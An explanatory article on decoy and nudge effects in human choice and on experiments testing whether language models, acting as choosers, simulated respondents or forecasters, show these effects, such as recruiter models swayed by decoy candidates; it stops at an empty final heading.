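# Decoys and Nudges in Language Models Compared with People

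## What decoys and nudges are, and how they are tested on a language model

A person's choice between two products can change even when both products stay the same. A shop can sell more of one by adding a third product that almost nobody buys, which marketing researchers call a decoy. A shop can also preselect one option, recommend it or make its best feature easier to find. These are called nudges. Researchers have measured decoy effects in people since the early 1980s. They now give the same kinds of choices to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to test whether the models' choices shift as people's do and whether a model can predict how people's choices will shift.

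People who let a model shop or shortlist for them need to know what sways it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that delegating a decision presumes it will not hinge on superficial cues. People who design policies and products need to know whether a model reacts to a change roughly as people would, since forecasts from simulated participants are useful only if it does. Commercial services already offer AI participants for market research, according to *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), and *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) describes the hope of forecasting a trial's outcome before anyone collects human data.

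### The decoy experiment

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) ran the experiment that most later work copies. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film, and television sets, and described each option by two attributes. For beer, these were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating out of 100. One beer cost $1.80 and scored 50, while another cost $2.60 and scored 70. Neither is better on both attributes, so the buyer has to decide whether 20 more points of quality are worth another 80 cents.

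A third beer costs $2.20 and has a score of 40. It costs more than the $1.80 beer and tastes worse, so a buyer who notices this has no reason to take it. Its only advantage over the $2.60 beer is its price. In this menu the $1.80 beer is the target, the $2.60 beer is the competitor, and the third beer is the decoy, an option worse than the target in every respect but not worse than the competitor in every respect. (Huber and colleagues also used decoys that tie with the target on one attribute and lose on the other.) Which beer is the target depends on the decoy. Some of the students instead saw a third beer at $3.00 with a score of 70, which made the $2.60 beer the target.

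The attraction effect, or decoy effect, is the rise in the target's share of choices when the decoy joins the menu:

attraction effect = P(target | target, competitor, decoy) − P(target | target, competitor)

Here P(x | menu) is the probability that a chooser takes x from the menu listed after the bar. Suppose buyers split 50/50 between the two original beers, and that with the decoy present 62 percent take the target, 36 percent the competitor and 2 percent the decoy, which is about how often students took the decoy in the 1982 experiment. The attraction effect is 62 − 50 = 12 percentage points. Researchers sometimes leave out the people who took the decoy, as Huber and colleagues did in one of their tests. The target's share is then 62/98, or about 63 percent, and the effect is about 13 points. The two measures stay close as long as hardly anyone picks the decoy, but a language model may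 pick it more often.

A third option can also shift choices without being inferior to either of the others. Suppose the added beer costs $3.40 and scores 85, making it the most expensive and the best, with the $2.60 beer now in the middle. The compromise effect is the rise in an option's share when an added extreme option makes it the middle one. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted this effect by reasoning that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option they can best justify, and that a middle option is easy to justify when they don't know which attribute matters more. But the $3.40 beer will also win buyers, many of them from the $2.60 beer. Simonson therefore predicted only that the middle option would gain relative to the other original option, and left open whether its own share would rise or fall.

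### Regularity and irrelevant alternatives

Theories of choice contain two consistency rules that bear on these results, and it helps to keep them apart.

Regularity, the weaker rule, is that adding an option should never raise another option's share. Formally, if menu B contains everything in menu A and possibly more, then P(x | A) ≥ P(x | B) for every x in A. A person with a fixed ranking who takes the target from three beers would also take it from any two that include it, so adding a third beer can only lower the target's share or leave it unchanged.

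Independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce formulated in 1959, is a stricter condition. Under it, the ratio between two options' shares should stay the same whatever other options are available, so a new option must reduce the existing options' shares in proportion to their size. The table starts from a 50/50 split and shows four possible results of adding a third option.

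| Target / competitor / added option (%) | Target's share divided by competitor's | Regularity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 / 49 / 2 | 1.00 | holds | holds |
| 48 / 36 / 16 | 1.33 | holds | fails |
| 62 / 36 / 2 | 1.72 | fails | fails |
| 36 / 62 / 2 | 0.58 | fails | fails |

Regularity cannot fail while independence holds, so no row shows that combination. If the ratio between the two original options' shares stays the same and the new option is ever chosen, both original shares must fall.

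The 48/36/16 result could be a compromise effect, with the middle option losing a little and its rival losing a lot, but ordinary substitution produces the same numbers when the new option resembles the competitor and takes its buyers. People with stable rankings can produce this result, so a failure of independence does not by itself show that the menu changed anyone's mind. A failure of regularity does show this, sampling error aside, since some choosers must have moved to the target because of an option they did not take. This is why the attraction effect mattered to theorists. Huber and colleagues quote Luce's 1977 remark that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet refuted. The effect was also surprising because a decoy usually resembles the target and, by the usual reasoning about substitutes, should take the most share from it.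 In the last row, the decoy backfires and the attraction effect is −14 points, which also violates regularity.

### Nudges and treatment effects

A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them or changing incentives much. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) uses a game in which the player picks one of several baskets of prizes and spends points to uncover what the baskets hold. The game includes a clear example of each common kind of nudge. A default is the option a person or model gets unless they choose another; in the game, the player accepts a preselected basket or declines it and plays on. A suggestion points to one option without selecting it, either early, at the start of a round, or late, after the player has picked a basket. Highlighting makes some information easier to reach, here by reducing the points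 needed to uncover one prize from 3 to 1. This changes incentives slightly, which the definition allows. In a web shop, the nudge is often a line of text under a product's name that labels it a best seller.

Experiments on decoys and nudges have the same statistical form. The treatment effect is the difference an intervention makes to a person's outcome, compared with what the same person would have done without it, and its mean over a population is the average treatment effect. Nobody can make the same choice for the first time twice, so experimenters usually assign some participants at random to the plain version (the control condition) and the rest to the altered one (the treatment condition). The gap between the two groups' average outcomes is then an estimate of the average treatment effect. In the notation of Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group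 Experiment Results*, slightly simplified:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y(1) is what a person would do with the treatment, Y(0) is what the same person would do without it, and E averages over people. If Y is 1 when the person chooses the target and 0 otherwise, the attraction effect is the average treatment effect of adding a decoy. Zhu and colleagues define one τ for human participants and another for simulated ones, and are interested in how the two compare.

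Heterogeneity is variation in the treatment effect between people or groups. An average effect of 12 points could mean 12 points in every group, or 24 points among the young and none among the old, and a company choosing where to use a decoy would want to know which. A simulation can predict the average correctly but get this variation wrong. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly predicts more risk-taking when a choice is worded in terms of losses but misses which respondents are most sensitive to that wording.

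### Chooser, simulated respondent, forecaster

Experimenters use language models in three different roles, and much confusion about whether models "have" the decoy effect comes from running them together.

A language model can be asked to choose for itself or for a user. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) show a model two product cards, tell it that a customer wants to buy, and ask which product it would recommend. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) ask a model to pick a job candidate.

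A simulated respondent is a language model that answers as a described person. The description, called the persona, can be as brief as an age and a political party or as detailed as a long interview. A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers, so that researchers can compare the two question by question. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested such twins on decoy and compromise questions.

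A forecaster predicts the result of an experiment, for instance that a decoy will add 8 points to the target's share. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) is about predictions of this kind for published field experiments. A model asked to "predict" can instead be a simulated respondent, as in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), where the prompt asks the model to predict how one interviewed participant will answer a survey. The model gives a single person's answer, and researchers have to compute any treatment effect from many such answers.

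Suppose a decoy raises the share of people who choose the target from 50 to 62 percent, while a model picks the target half the time with or without the decoy. If the model is choosing for a user, this is a good result, because the decoy gives no reason to prefer the target. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a recruiter model that did respond to decoys would reward an applicant for sending in a second, fake and inferior CV. If the model is simulating respondents, the same result is a 12-point error, and a shop that relied on it would wrongly conclude that the decoy does nothing. If the model is asked to forecast the decoy's effect on people, it might answer "about 12 points" without contradicting either of the other results, since it has processed a lot of text about decoys.

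That forecast might rest on leakage, meaning that the model reproduces a published result because the result was in its training data. Leakage can also make simulated respondents seem more accurate than they are, so the twin researchers wrote new decoy questions that could not have been in the training data. Leakage matters less when a model makes choices for a user, because an assistant that is swayed by decoys causes the same problem whether or not it picked up the habit from published results.

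Statistical realism is how closely simulated respondents' answers resemble real answers within a condition. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) discusses at length how this differs from recovering the change between conditions. If the share of people choosing an option rises from 50 to 62 percent, simulated respondents who stay at 55 percent are never more than 7 points off but miss the effect entirely. Simulated respondents who go from 75 to 87 percent are 25 points off in both conditions but get the effect exactly right.

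### Getting a choice probability out of a model

In a study of people, "62 percent" is the share of participants who chose an option. A single answer from a model doesn't give a percentage, so the experimenter needs a way to estimate the probability that the model chooses that option.

The most direct way to measure how likely a model is to choose each option is to read the probabilities it computes. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the model has to reply with a single letter, the probabilities of A, B and C are the choice probabilities. Valkanova and Yordanov did this with a GPT-3.5 model. They took the 100 most likely tokens, added together variants of the same letter, such as capital and lower case, and rescaled the totals to sum to one. In *Instructed to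 Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) also compared the probabilities of the permitted answers for base models, which tended to respond to a question with more questions. For models that had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer, they mostly took the answer from the generated text. This is sensible, but a gap between base and tuned models could be partly due to the difference in measurement.

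Companies often do not expose token probabilities, in which case the experimenter has to ask repeatedly and count the answers. Valkanova and Yordanov sampled GPT-4 Turbo 100 times for each of six orderings of the candidates, or 600 answers per menu. If the true share is near 50 percent, a share estimated from 600 independent answers has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 3. That is precise enough to clearly detect a 12-point effect but not a 3-point one.

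Counting also requires that the model's answers vary. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model gives its most likely answer practically every time. A shift in an option's probability from 55 to 67 percent then disappears, while a shift from 49 to 51 percent looks like a jump from 0 to 100. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) avoided the worst of this problem by asking a model thousands of different product questions, once each, and calculating shares across questions. They could get neither token probabilities nor temperature control for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model's "62 percent" may therefore describe the randomness of its answers to one question or the spread of its answers over many questions, and neither is quite equivalent to 62 out of 100 people choosing an option.

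Researchers can also ask the model for a number. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) compares a plain choice, a preference score from 0 to 100, and a choice followed by a confidence rating. A model that gives an option a score of 62 will not necessarily choose it 62% of the time. Buecheler and colleagues do not equate stated probabilities with choice frequencies for a model that reports its own choice probabilities.

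All of these methods share a weakness. Language models tend to favour options for their place in the list, and some labels over others, A over B for instance. Imagine a model that always takes whatever comes first. If the two-option menu lists the competitor first and the three-option menu lists the target first, the experiment will report an attraction effect of 100 points. Experimenters therefore run every order, two for a pair and six for a trio, and average, so that each option spends equal time in each place and under each label. (To learn whether place or label is doing the work, they have to vary the two separately.)

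Rotating the order of the options removes position bias from the average, but it does not make the model attend to the products. Under rotation, the model that always picks the first option chooses each of two options half the time, which Buecheler and colleagues warn looks exactly like indifference. When a decoy is added, it chooses each of the three options a third of the time. The target's share falls from 50 to 33 percent, an apparent attraction effect of −17 points, even though the model never compared the beers. The problem can be detected from the decoy's share, which would also be 33 percent but should be close to zero for a chooser that reads the menu.

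## How large and how stable the effects are in people

Researchers disagree about how large the decoy effect is in people, which they need to know to judge whether a model responds as people do. The usual starting point is the 1982 experiment with beers, cars and television sets, in which Huber and colleagues found that a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average. The increase varied a good deal by product and was 16 points for television sets but 2 for lotteries. It also depended on the type of decoy. Decoys such as a third beer with the target's price but a lower quality score added 13 points, while decoys such as a beer with the target's quality but a price between those of the two original beers added only 4.

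Some decoys lowered the target's share instead of raising it. For one of the two beers, one decoy raised the share from 43 to 63 percent and another lowered it from 43 to 35 percent. But fewer than 40 students saw each of those decoys, so the standard error of either comparison is about 10 points, and chance would produce a few reversals even if every decoy worked equally well. The target's share rose in 18 of the 24 comparisons of this kind.

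The same experiment also produced a much smaller estimate of 3 points. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again from menus without decoys, and Huber and colleagues compared each student's two sets of answers. Students chose the target 56 percent of the time with the decoy and 53 percent without it. The researchers attributed the small difference to students repeating their earlier choices. If that is right, the 9-point figure is the better standard for a language model, since a model queried in separate sessions has no earlier answer to repeat.

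### Numbers, pictures and the replication dispute

Most later experiments kept the original format and described each product with two numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, objected that shoppers rarely see products described this way. They ran 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 people, in which participants could taste, see or otherwise recognise at least one attribute. In one study, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also sampled a half-strength grape. The usual decoy effect should have made normal grape more popular when the weaker version was included, but 39 percent chose normal grape with it and 53 percent without it.

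In Frederick and colleagues' raw figures, the target's share rose in 3 studies, stayed level in 2 and fell in 14, with an average change of about −6 points, although they describe falls as just as common as rises. Only one of the falls was statistically significant, and some of the decline is ordinary substitution, because up to 13 percent of people chose the decoy. A study with 250 people has a standard error of about 6 points, so a single result is weak evidence, but 19 results that average below zero are hard to reconcile with a general effect of +9 points.

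They then kept the products the same and changed only how they presented one attribute. They showed a gamble's chance of winning as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating or a photograph. The table shows the target's share without and with the decoy.

| Target and competitor | Attribute as a number | Attribute as a picture |
|---|---|---|
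| 28% chance of $516, against 73% chance of $197 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| 28% chance of $33, against 73% chance of $12 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| $350 television, against a better one at $503 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

All three effects in the number column were significant, and none in the picture column was, though the fall for televisions came close. A repeat of the television study with 4,033 web users gave a less clear result. With numerical ratings, the target's share barely changed, from 29 to 28 percent, and 16 percent of people chose the decoy. Frederick and colleagues assumed that those people had clicked at random and that as many others had chosen the remaining options by chance. After they subtracted these random choices, the target's share rose from 10 to 23 percent. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the size of the effect depend on a guess about people who weren't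 reading. The same problem arises with a model that picks options by their position.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, across 23 product classes. Eleven attempts produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than expected from the studies' statistical power. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions each shrank the effect substantially.

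Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect*. They argued that the effect needs certain conditions, and that studies that don't meet them will give inconsistent results. People have to notice that the target beats the decoy. They should not already strongly prefer the target or the competitor, differ too much in how they weigh the attributes, or feel strongly about the decoy.

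Several of the realistic menus break these conditions. Someone who dislikes grape will still dislike it whatever the other options are. In the hotel-room study, 13 percent of people chose the decoy, so they presumably didn't see it as worse. The one significant fall came when researchers added a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water to a menu of bottled waters, and its name may have put people off the other spring water too. The reply therefore explains many of the null results, but it also greatly limits where the effect should be expected, because a shop seldom meets all four conditions at once.

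The attraction effect may depend on whether attributes differ in amount or in kind, rather than on whether they are shown as numbers or pictures. In *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023), the effect was robust among 4,602 adults when the pictured attributes differed in amount, and it reversed among 6,005 adults when they differed in kind, as flavours do. This distinction fits the Kool-Aid result but not the result for probability wheels, which differ in amount and produced no effect.

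Pooled analyses of past experiments look steadier, provided they measure the target's share relative to the competitor's. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found robust shifts in relative share for both the attraction and the compromise effect. Effects on the target's own share are less dependable. *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995) found that independence of irrelevant alternatives failed throughout, but regularity failed only when the target was the higher-quality brand. A decoy beside the cheaper brand typically improved that brand's position against its rival without raising its own share. A model that reacts equally to decoys for cheap and expensive products would therefore differ from people even if its average effect matched theirs.

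### Shops, flight searches and large samples

Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, looked for the decoy effect in 3.6 million wine purchases by 755,158 customers of a British grocery chain. They measured each wine's quality by its star rating on Vivino, a wine-rating app. They had no record of what was on the shelves, so they inferred which wines each shopper could choose from by looking at what other customers bought in the same store on the same day. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other better rated, and checked whether shoppers favoured a wine when it beat the average of the surrounding wines on both price and rating.

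Shoppers leaned slightly toward wines that dominated others. When neither wine in a pair did, purchases split evenly between the two. The regression coefficients correspond to a shift of about 2 points when the cheaper wine dominated and about 1 point when the better one did. The shift almost disappeared among people who bought wine often, perhaps because they already knew what they liked. Wines were not assigned to stores at random, so other differences between stores could account for part of such a small effect. The inferred menus also leave out every wine that nobody bought that day, including what would be the purest decoys.

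*No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised experiment on a flight-search site that found no general decoy effect. The site normally highlights the cheapest and the fastest itinerary above its list of results. For some users, it also highlighted a third itinerary as a decoy for one of those two. The main analysis covers 146,851 searches by 44,255 users. About 17 percent of users selected at least one flight, with or without the decoy. In searches where the decoy could have favoured either recommendation, about 2 percent of users chose the one it favoured and about 2 percent chose the other. Rafai and colleagues repeated this comparison in 12 subgroups and found a significant gain for the favoured recommendation only among people searching more than four weeks ahead, and one such result in 12 would not be surprising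 by chance.

This is good evidence against a large effect on that site, and weaker evidence against a small one. The decoy was already in everyone's long list of results, so the experiment tested the effect of drawing attention to a decoy, which is a milder treatment than adding one. Few users chose either recommended flight, and based on the reported test statistic, the split between the two among those users could have shifted by up to roughly 5 points. That rules out the 9-point effect from 1982 but not the 1 or 2 points in the wine data.

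There is little other field evidence. Rafai and colleagues knew of only one earlier test with real customers, which used baked beans in a grocery store, and a study of hand hygiene in a food factory that has since been retracted because of anomalies in the data. However, Wu and Cosguner (2020) estimated that decoys raise an online diamond retailer's profit by 14.3 percent. Diamonds are sold online by weight and grade, which is close to the numerical format used in laboratory experiments.

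*Decoy offers and consumer choice* reports a much larger figure, from an online experiment that the British consumer organisation Which? ran with 4,036 people in 2024. Participants first chose between pairs of broadband packages until Which? had found the one each person preferred. They then saw that package beside a decoy and the next faster and more expensive package, which most of them had just turned down. After some exclusions, people took the more expensive package in 17 percent of choices, and it cost £36 to £120 more a year. The share was 24 percent with three packages and a fully dominated decoy, and 11 percent with five packages and a decoy that was £1 a month cheaper than the more expensive package but considerably slower.

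Every menu in the second stage contained a decoy, so the 17 percent includes people who would have changed their minds anyway. The 1982 retest gives an idea of how many that could be. When students had picked the competitor from the pair, 26 percent of their choices went to the target in the menu with the decoy, but 14 percent of choices moved from target to competitor, and the target's net gain was only 3 points. The comparison in Which? between its two kinds of decoy is more reliable, because random changes of mind should be about equally common with both. The dominated kind did move more people.

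The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's "nudge unit", randomised whether people saw a decoy. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) is mainly about whether AI advice protects people from biases, but 1,163 of its British and American participants answered without AI. They chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print-and-online subscription for $125, and half of them also saw the decoy, a print-only subscription for $125. This menu is probably the best-known example of a decoy. Dan Ariely's bestseller *Predictably Irrational* (2008) opens with it and reports that, in a class of business students, the decoy raised the share choosing print-and-online from 32 to 84 percent, a result that Frederick and colleagues failed to replicate.

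Among BIT's participants, the decoy lowered the cheap subscription's share by about 10 points, from 78 percent, but did not raise the target's share. This implies that those choices went to the print-only decoy. A researcher who measures the competitor's loss would therefore report a 10-point decoy effect, even though the target gained no share. The participants were not unusually rational, since they were 29 points more likely to keep an inferior meeting room after paying $300 for it than after paying a $30 deposit.

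### Defaults and other nudges

Defaults have a stronger reputation than decoys, largely because of research on organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to be a donor, 42 percent agreed to donate. When the default was to be one, 82 percent remained donors, and when there was no default, 79 percent chose to donate. Almost all of the 40-point gap between the two defaults came from the non-donor default, which lowered donation by 37 points compared with no default, while the donor default raised it by only 3.

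The question was hypothetical. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found consent rates above 85 percent in most countries that presume consent and below 30 percent in those that do not. But they estimated that presuming consent increases actual donations by only about 16 percent, since a donation also depends on families and hospitals.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies and found that defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's d). For a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who choose the default option from 50 to 77 percent. The effects varied widely. They tended to be larger for consumer choices and smaller for environmental ones, and some defaults did nothing or backfired.

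The evidence on nudges in general is more contested. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43, or a rise from 50 to about 69 percent on the same scale. But an average of published results is too high if small studies are published only when they find an effect, and Mertens and colleagues saw signs of this in their data. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias*, a reply by Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), reanalysed the data with statistical models that adjust for selective publication. The average fell to 0.04, or a rise from 50 to about 52 percent.

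The title is stronger than the analysis supports. Any such correction depends on assumptions about unseen results, and an average over labels, reminders and defaults does not describe any one of them well. Maier and colleagues also found large differences between studies and acknowledged that some nudges might work even if the average is close to zero.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided the problem of unpublished results by including every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average nudge raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a set of trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges. The government trials mostly changed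 letters, emails and other messages, and hardly any changed a default, so 1.4 points is a fair estimate for a reworded letter but not for a preselected option.

### Which people a model should match

A model can reproduce a well-known published result and still predict people's behavior poorly. Suppose a simulated respondent chooses the print-and-online subscription 32 percent of the time without the decoy and 84 percent of the time with it. This matches the result from Ariely's class exactly, possibly because the book or one of its many retellings was in the training data. But it also predicts a 52-point rise for a population like BIT's, where there was none. Similarly, a model that expects a reminder letter to add 8.7 points agrees with the academic journals but overestimates the effect in government trials by a factor of about six.

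A model unaffected by decoys would look human on the magazine menu and the flight-search site, but not on the numerical gambles, where a decoy nearly doubled the target's share or increased it even more.

A language model usually reads about a product as a price and a rating in a line of text, the format in which people show the attraction effect most reliably. Even a model that copied people perfectly in that format could overstate a decoy's effect in a shop, where customers see and handle the goods. A published figure for people is therefore a risky standard for judging a model unless its menu, format and measure of the effect all match the model's task. Giving the same menus to a new, reasonably large sample of people is safer.

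## Decoy experiments in which the model makes the choice

Most decoy experiments on language models test only the model, comparing its choices with and without the decoy, and take the human effect from earlier publications. Such experiments can show that a model's choice depends on the other options on the menu, but not that it depends on them as strongly as people's choices do, because the human effect changes with the menu and its format. The best-known experiments also used models from 2024 or earlier, which companies have since replaced, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

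### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Itzhak and colleagues asked whether instruction tuning makes a model more prone to decoys and to two other human biases. They wrote questions that offered a choice of frying pans, phones, cars or properties, and described each option by a price and a quality rating, as Huber and colleagues had. In one example, one phone brand costs $130 and has a quality rating of 40, and another costs $350 and has a rating of 60. They made each decoy by copying the target and raising its price by 25 or 50 percent, lowering its rating by 10 to 20 points, or both. Using four wordings per product and every order of the options, they produced 432 questions without a decoy and 5,184 with one.

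They gave each model a bias score, which is the attraction effect written as a fraction, so 0.20 means 20 percentage points. They calculated separate scores for decoys that favour the more expensive product and decoys that favour the cheaper one. The table gives both scores in percentage points.

| Model | Training | More expensive product is the target | Cheaper product is the target |
|---|---|---|---|
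| GPT-3 (davinci) | base | −15 | −17 |
| text-davinci-002 | instruction tuning | −13 | −8 |
| text-davinci-003 | instruction tuning and human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | base | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | instruction tuning | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | base | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction tuning | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 | tuned (no base version released) | +38 | +5 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones. The decoy score was higher after tuning in seven of the eight comparisons between a base model and a tuned one, although in two of them it rose by only 2 points. In the eighth, where the more expensive product was the target, Flan-T5 scored 20 points lower than its base model. The conclusion has firmer support from the other two biases, a preference for outcomes that are certain and a tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions.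 The tuned models scored higher on both in every family.

None of the tuned models shows a sizeable attraction effect with both kinds of target. Mistral Instruct and GPT-4 show it only when the more expensive, better-rated product is the target. Heath and Chatterjee found a similar asymmetry in people. Flan-T5 and text-davinci-003 show the opposite asymmetry.

Part of the rise in bias scores from GPT-3 to the tuned text-davinci-003 probably has little to do with decoys and reflects a model that had started to choose by content. GPT-3, a base model, chose the last option almost every time, even though Itzhak and colleagues corrected the base models' scores for a general preference for particular answers. With a rotating order, purely positional choice gives a score of −17 whatever the products are, and GPT-3 scored −15 and −17. A tuned model that chose by content and ignored the decoy completely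 would score 0, which would look like a 17-point increase in bias over GPT-3.

Flan-T5's scores have a different problem. Without a decoy, the model chose the more expensive product nearly 100 percent of the time, so adding a decoy could hardly raise that product's share. The share fell because the model sometimes chose the decoy, which cost even more. The cheaper product's share started near zero, so any extra randomness in the answers to a longer menu would also raise it, and the +20 may overstate the decoy's effect. Huber, Payne and Puto's conditions for the effect in people exclude menus like this one, where the chooser already has a strong preference.

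The scores also depend on small features of the prompt. GPT-4 sometimes did not choose an option, so Itzhak and colleagues first showed it an unrelated example, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. When they gave text-davinci-003 such an example, its score for the cheaper target fell from +8 to +3.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, later tested where a model's biases come from. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and measured 32 biases in the tuned models. Models that shared a base had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that tuning mostly adjusts tendencies already set by pretraining. Tuning didn't always strengthen those tendencies, and OLMo's preference for outcomes that are certain went from zero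 to slightly negative. The experiment reused the 2023 questions about certainty and belief but not the ones about decoys, so the origin of the decoy effect remains open.

### A third nurse

Valkanova and Yordanov designed their hiring experiment so that the model would have no reason to prefer either of the two original candidates. They told the model to act as an experienced and fair recruiter for a nursing job. The job requires clinical decision-making and patient care, which are equally important, and the recruiter wants extensive expertise in both. One candidate has 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the other has 6 and 3. Both hold a valid work permit, and the model has to answer with a single letter.

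The decoy is a third nurse with 2 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 5 in patient care. The 3/6 candidate has more of both and is therefore the target. The 6/3 candidate has more experience than the decoy in decision-making but less in patient care.

Valkanova and Yordanov used the same design for a full-stack developer, a welder, a house cleaner, a mechanical engineer and a social psychologist. For the last two jobs, one of the qualifications was a university degree. The decoy raised the target's probability of being hired for every job with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, except for the mechanical engineer with GPT-4 Turbo, where the change was not significant. The effect was larger on average with GPT-4 Turbo. Without the decoy, some targets' probability of being hired was far from 50 percent despite the symmetrical design, perhaps because the prompt always listed the same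 qualification first.

The GPT-4 results are less precise than 600 answers per menu would suggest. GPT-4's answers depended heavily on the order of the candidates, and within one order it often gave the same answer nearly every time. In one of the six orders for the nurse job, adding the decoy raised the target's probability from almost 0 to almost 1. If the answers are nearly uniform within every order, a change in a single order moves the average by about 17 points, which is enough to look like a large attraction effect. The significance tests assume that the 600 answers are independent. They show that the same six prompts would give much the same result again, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen with slightly different wording. The agreement across jobs is better evidence that the effect is real.

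### Where the decoy stands

A different decoy did shift GPT-4's choice of mechanical engineer. In the original set of candidates, the target had a PhD and 3 years of experience with design software, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy had a master's degree and 2 years. When the decoy had a PhD like the target, GPT-4 became significantly more likely to choose the target.

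Valkanova and Yordanov found this by moving the third candidate across the grid of qualifications, from 1 to 8 years of experience and from a certificate to a postdoc. They included phantom decoys, candidates who were better than the target but couldn't be chosen because they had no work permit. In experiments on human recruiters, a phantom decoy can also push choices toward the target. The table illustrates the positions with the nursing menu and gives the general pattern across jobs.

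| Third candidate (years of clinical decision-making / patient care) | Position | General effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 / 5 | worse than the target on both | target gains |
| 5 / 2 | worse than the competitor on both | competitor gains |
| 2 / 2 | worse than both candidates on both | little change |
| 4 / 7, no permit | better than the target on both, but unavailable | target gains, less consistently |
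| 1 / 8 | more extreme than the target, which becomes the middle option | target gains with GPT-4, less clearly with GPT-3.5 |
| 4 / 5 | more balanced than either candidate | target loses |

The effect depends on which of the original candidates the decoy resembles, so the third candidate is not merely confusing the model. The 1/8 nurse produces a stronger compromise effect than Simonson predicted for people, since the target's own share rises.

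The last row is weaker evidence of a bias because a 4/5 nurse fits a request for expertise in both areas quite well, so a recruiter with stable preferences could hire that person instead of the target.

The best position for a decoy depended on how the prompt described the qualification. When the prompt gave years of experience, decoys worked best if they were worse than the target on both attributes. When it gave degrees, decoys worked best if they had the same degree as the target, which explains the null result for the engineer. GPT-4 also responded to decoys over a wider area of the grid than GPT-3.5 did, and the size of its response varied more.

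Valkanova and Yordanov also tested the effect of gender by replacing "their" with "his" or "her" in the candidates' descriptions. With GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target significantly more when the two had the same gender. Male targets gained from almost any decoy, while a male decoy lowered the female target's chances in two of the six jobs. GPT-4 showed no significant average difference. In half the jobs, a decoy seemed to help more when its gender matched both the target's and the stereotype of the occupation, but six jobs are too few to establish this pattern. The GPT-3.5 result fits the explanation that a decoy works because it is easy to compare with the target, even on a trait irrelevant to the job.

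Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, drew similar maps for several GPT models and tested for four effects: attraction, compromise, similarity (a new option takes choices mainly from the option it most resembles) and repulsion (a decoy drives choices away from the target). They report all four, with maps that differ somewhat from people's, but their one-page abstract gives no effect sizes.

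Attraction and repulsion are opposites, so a model that shows both must be reacting to differences between the menus. A seller who knows only that a model responds to decoys can't tell which product a particular decoy will help. Xie and colleagues also asked the models for suggestions and lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how most people use a chatbot. They found that the other options on the menu influenced those answers too.

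### Warnings and separate scoring

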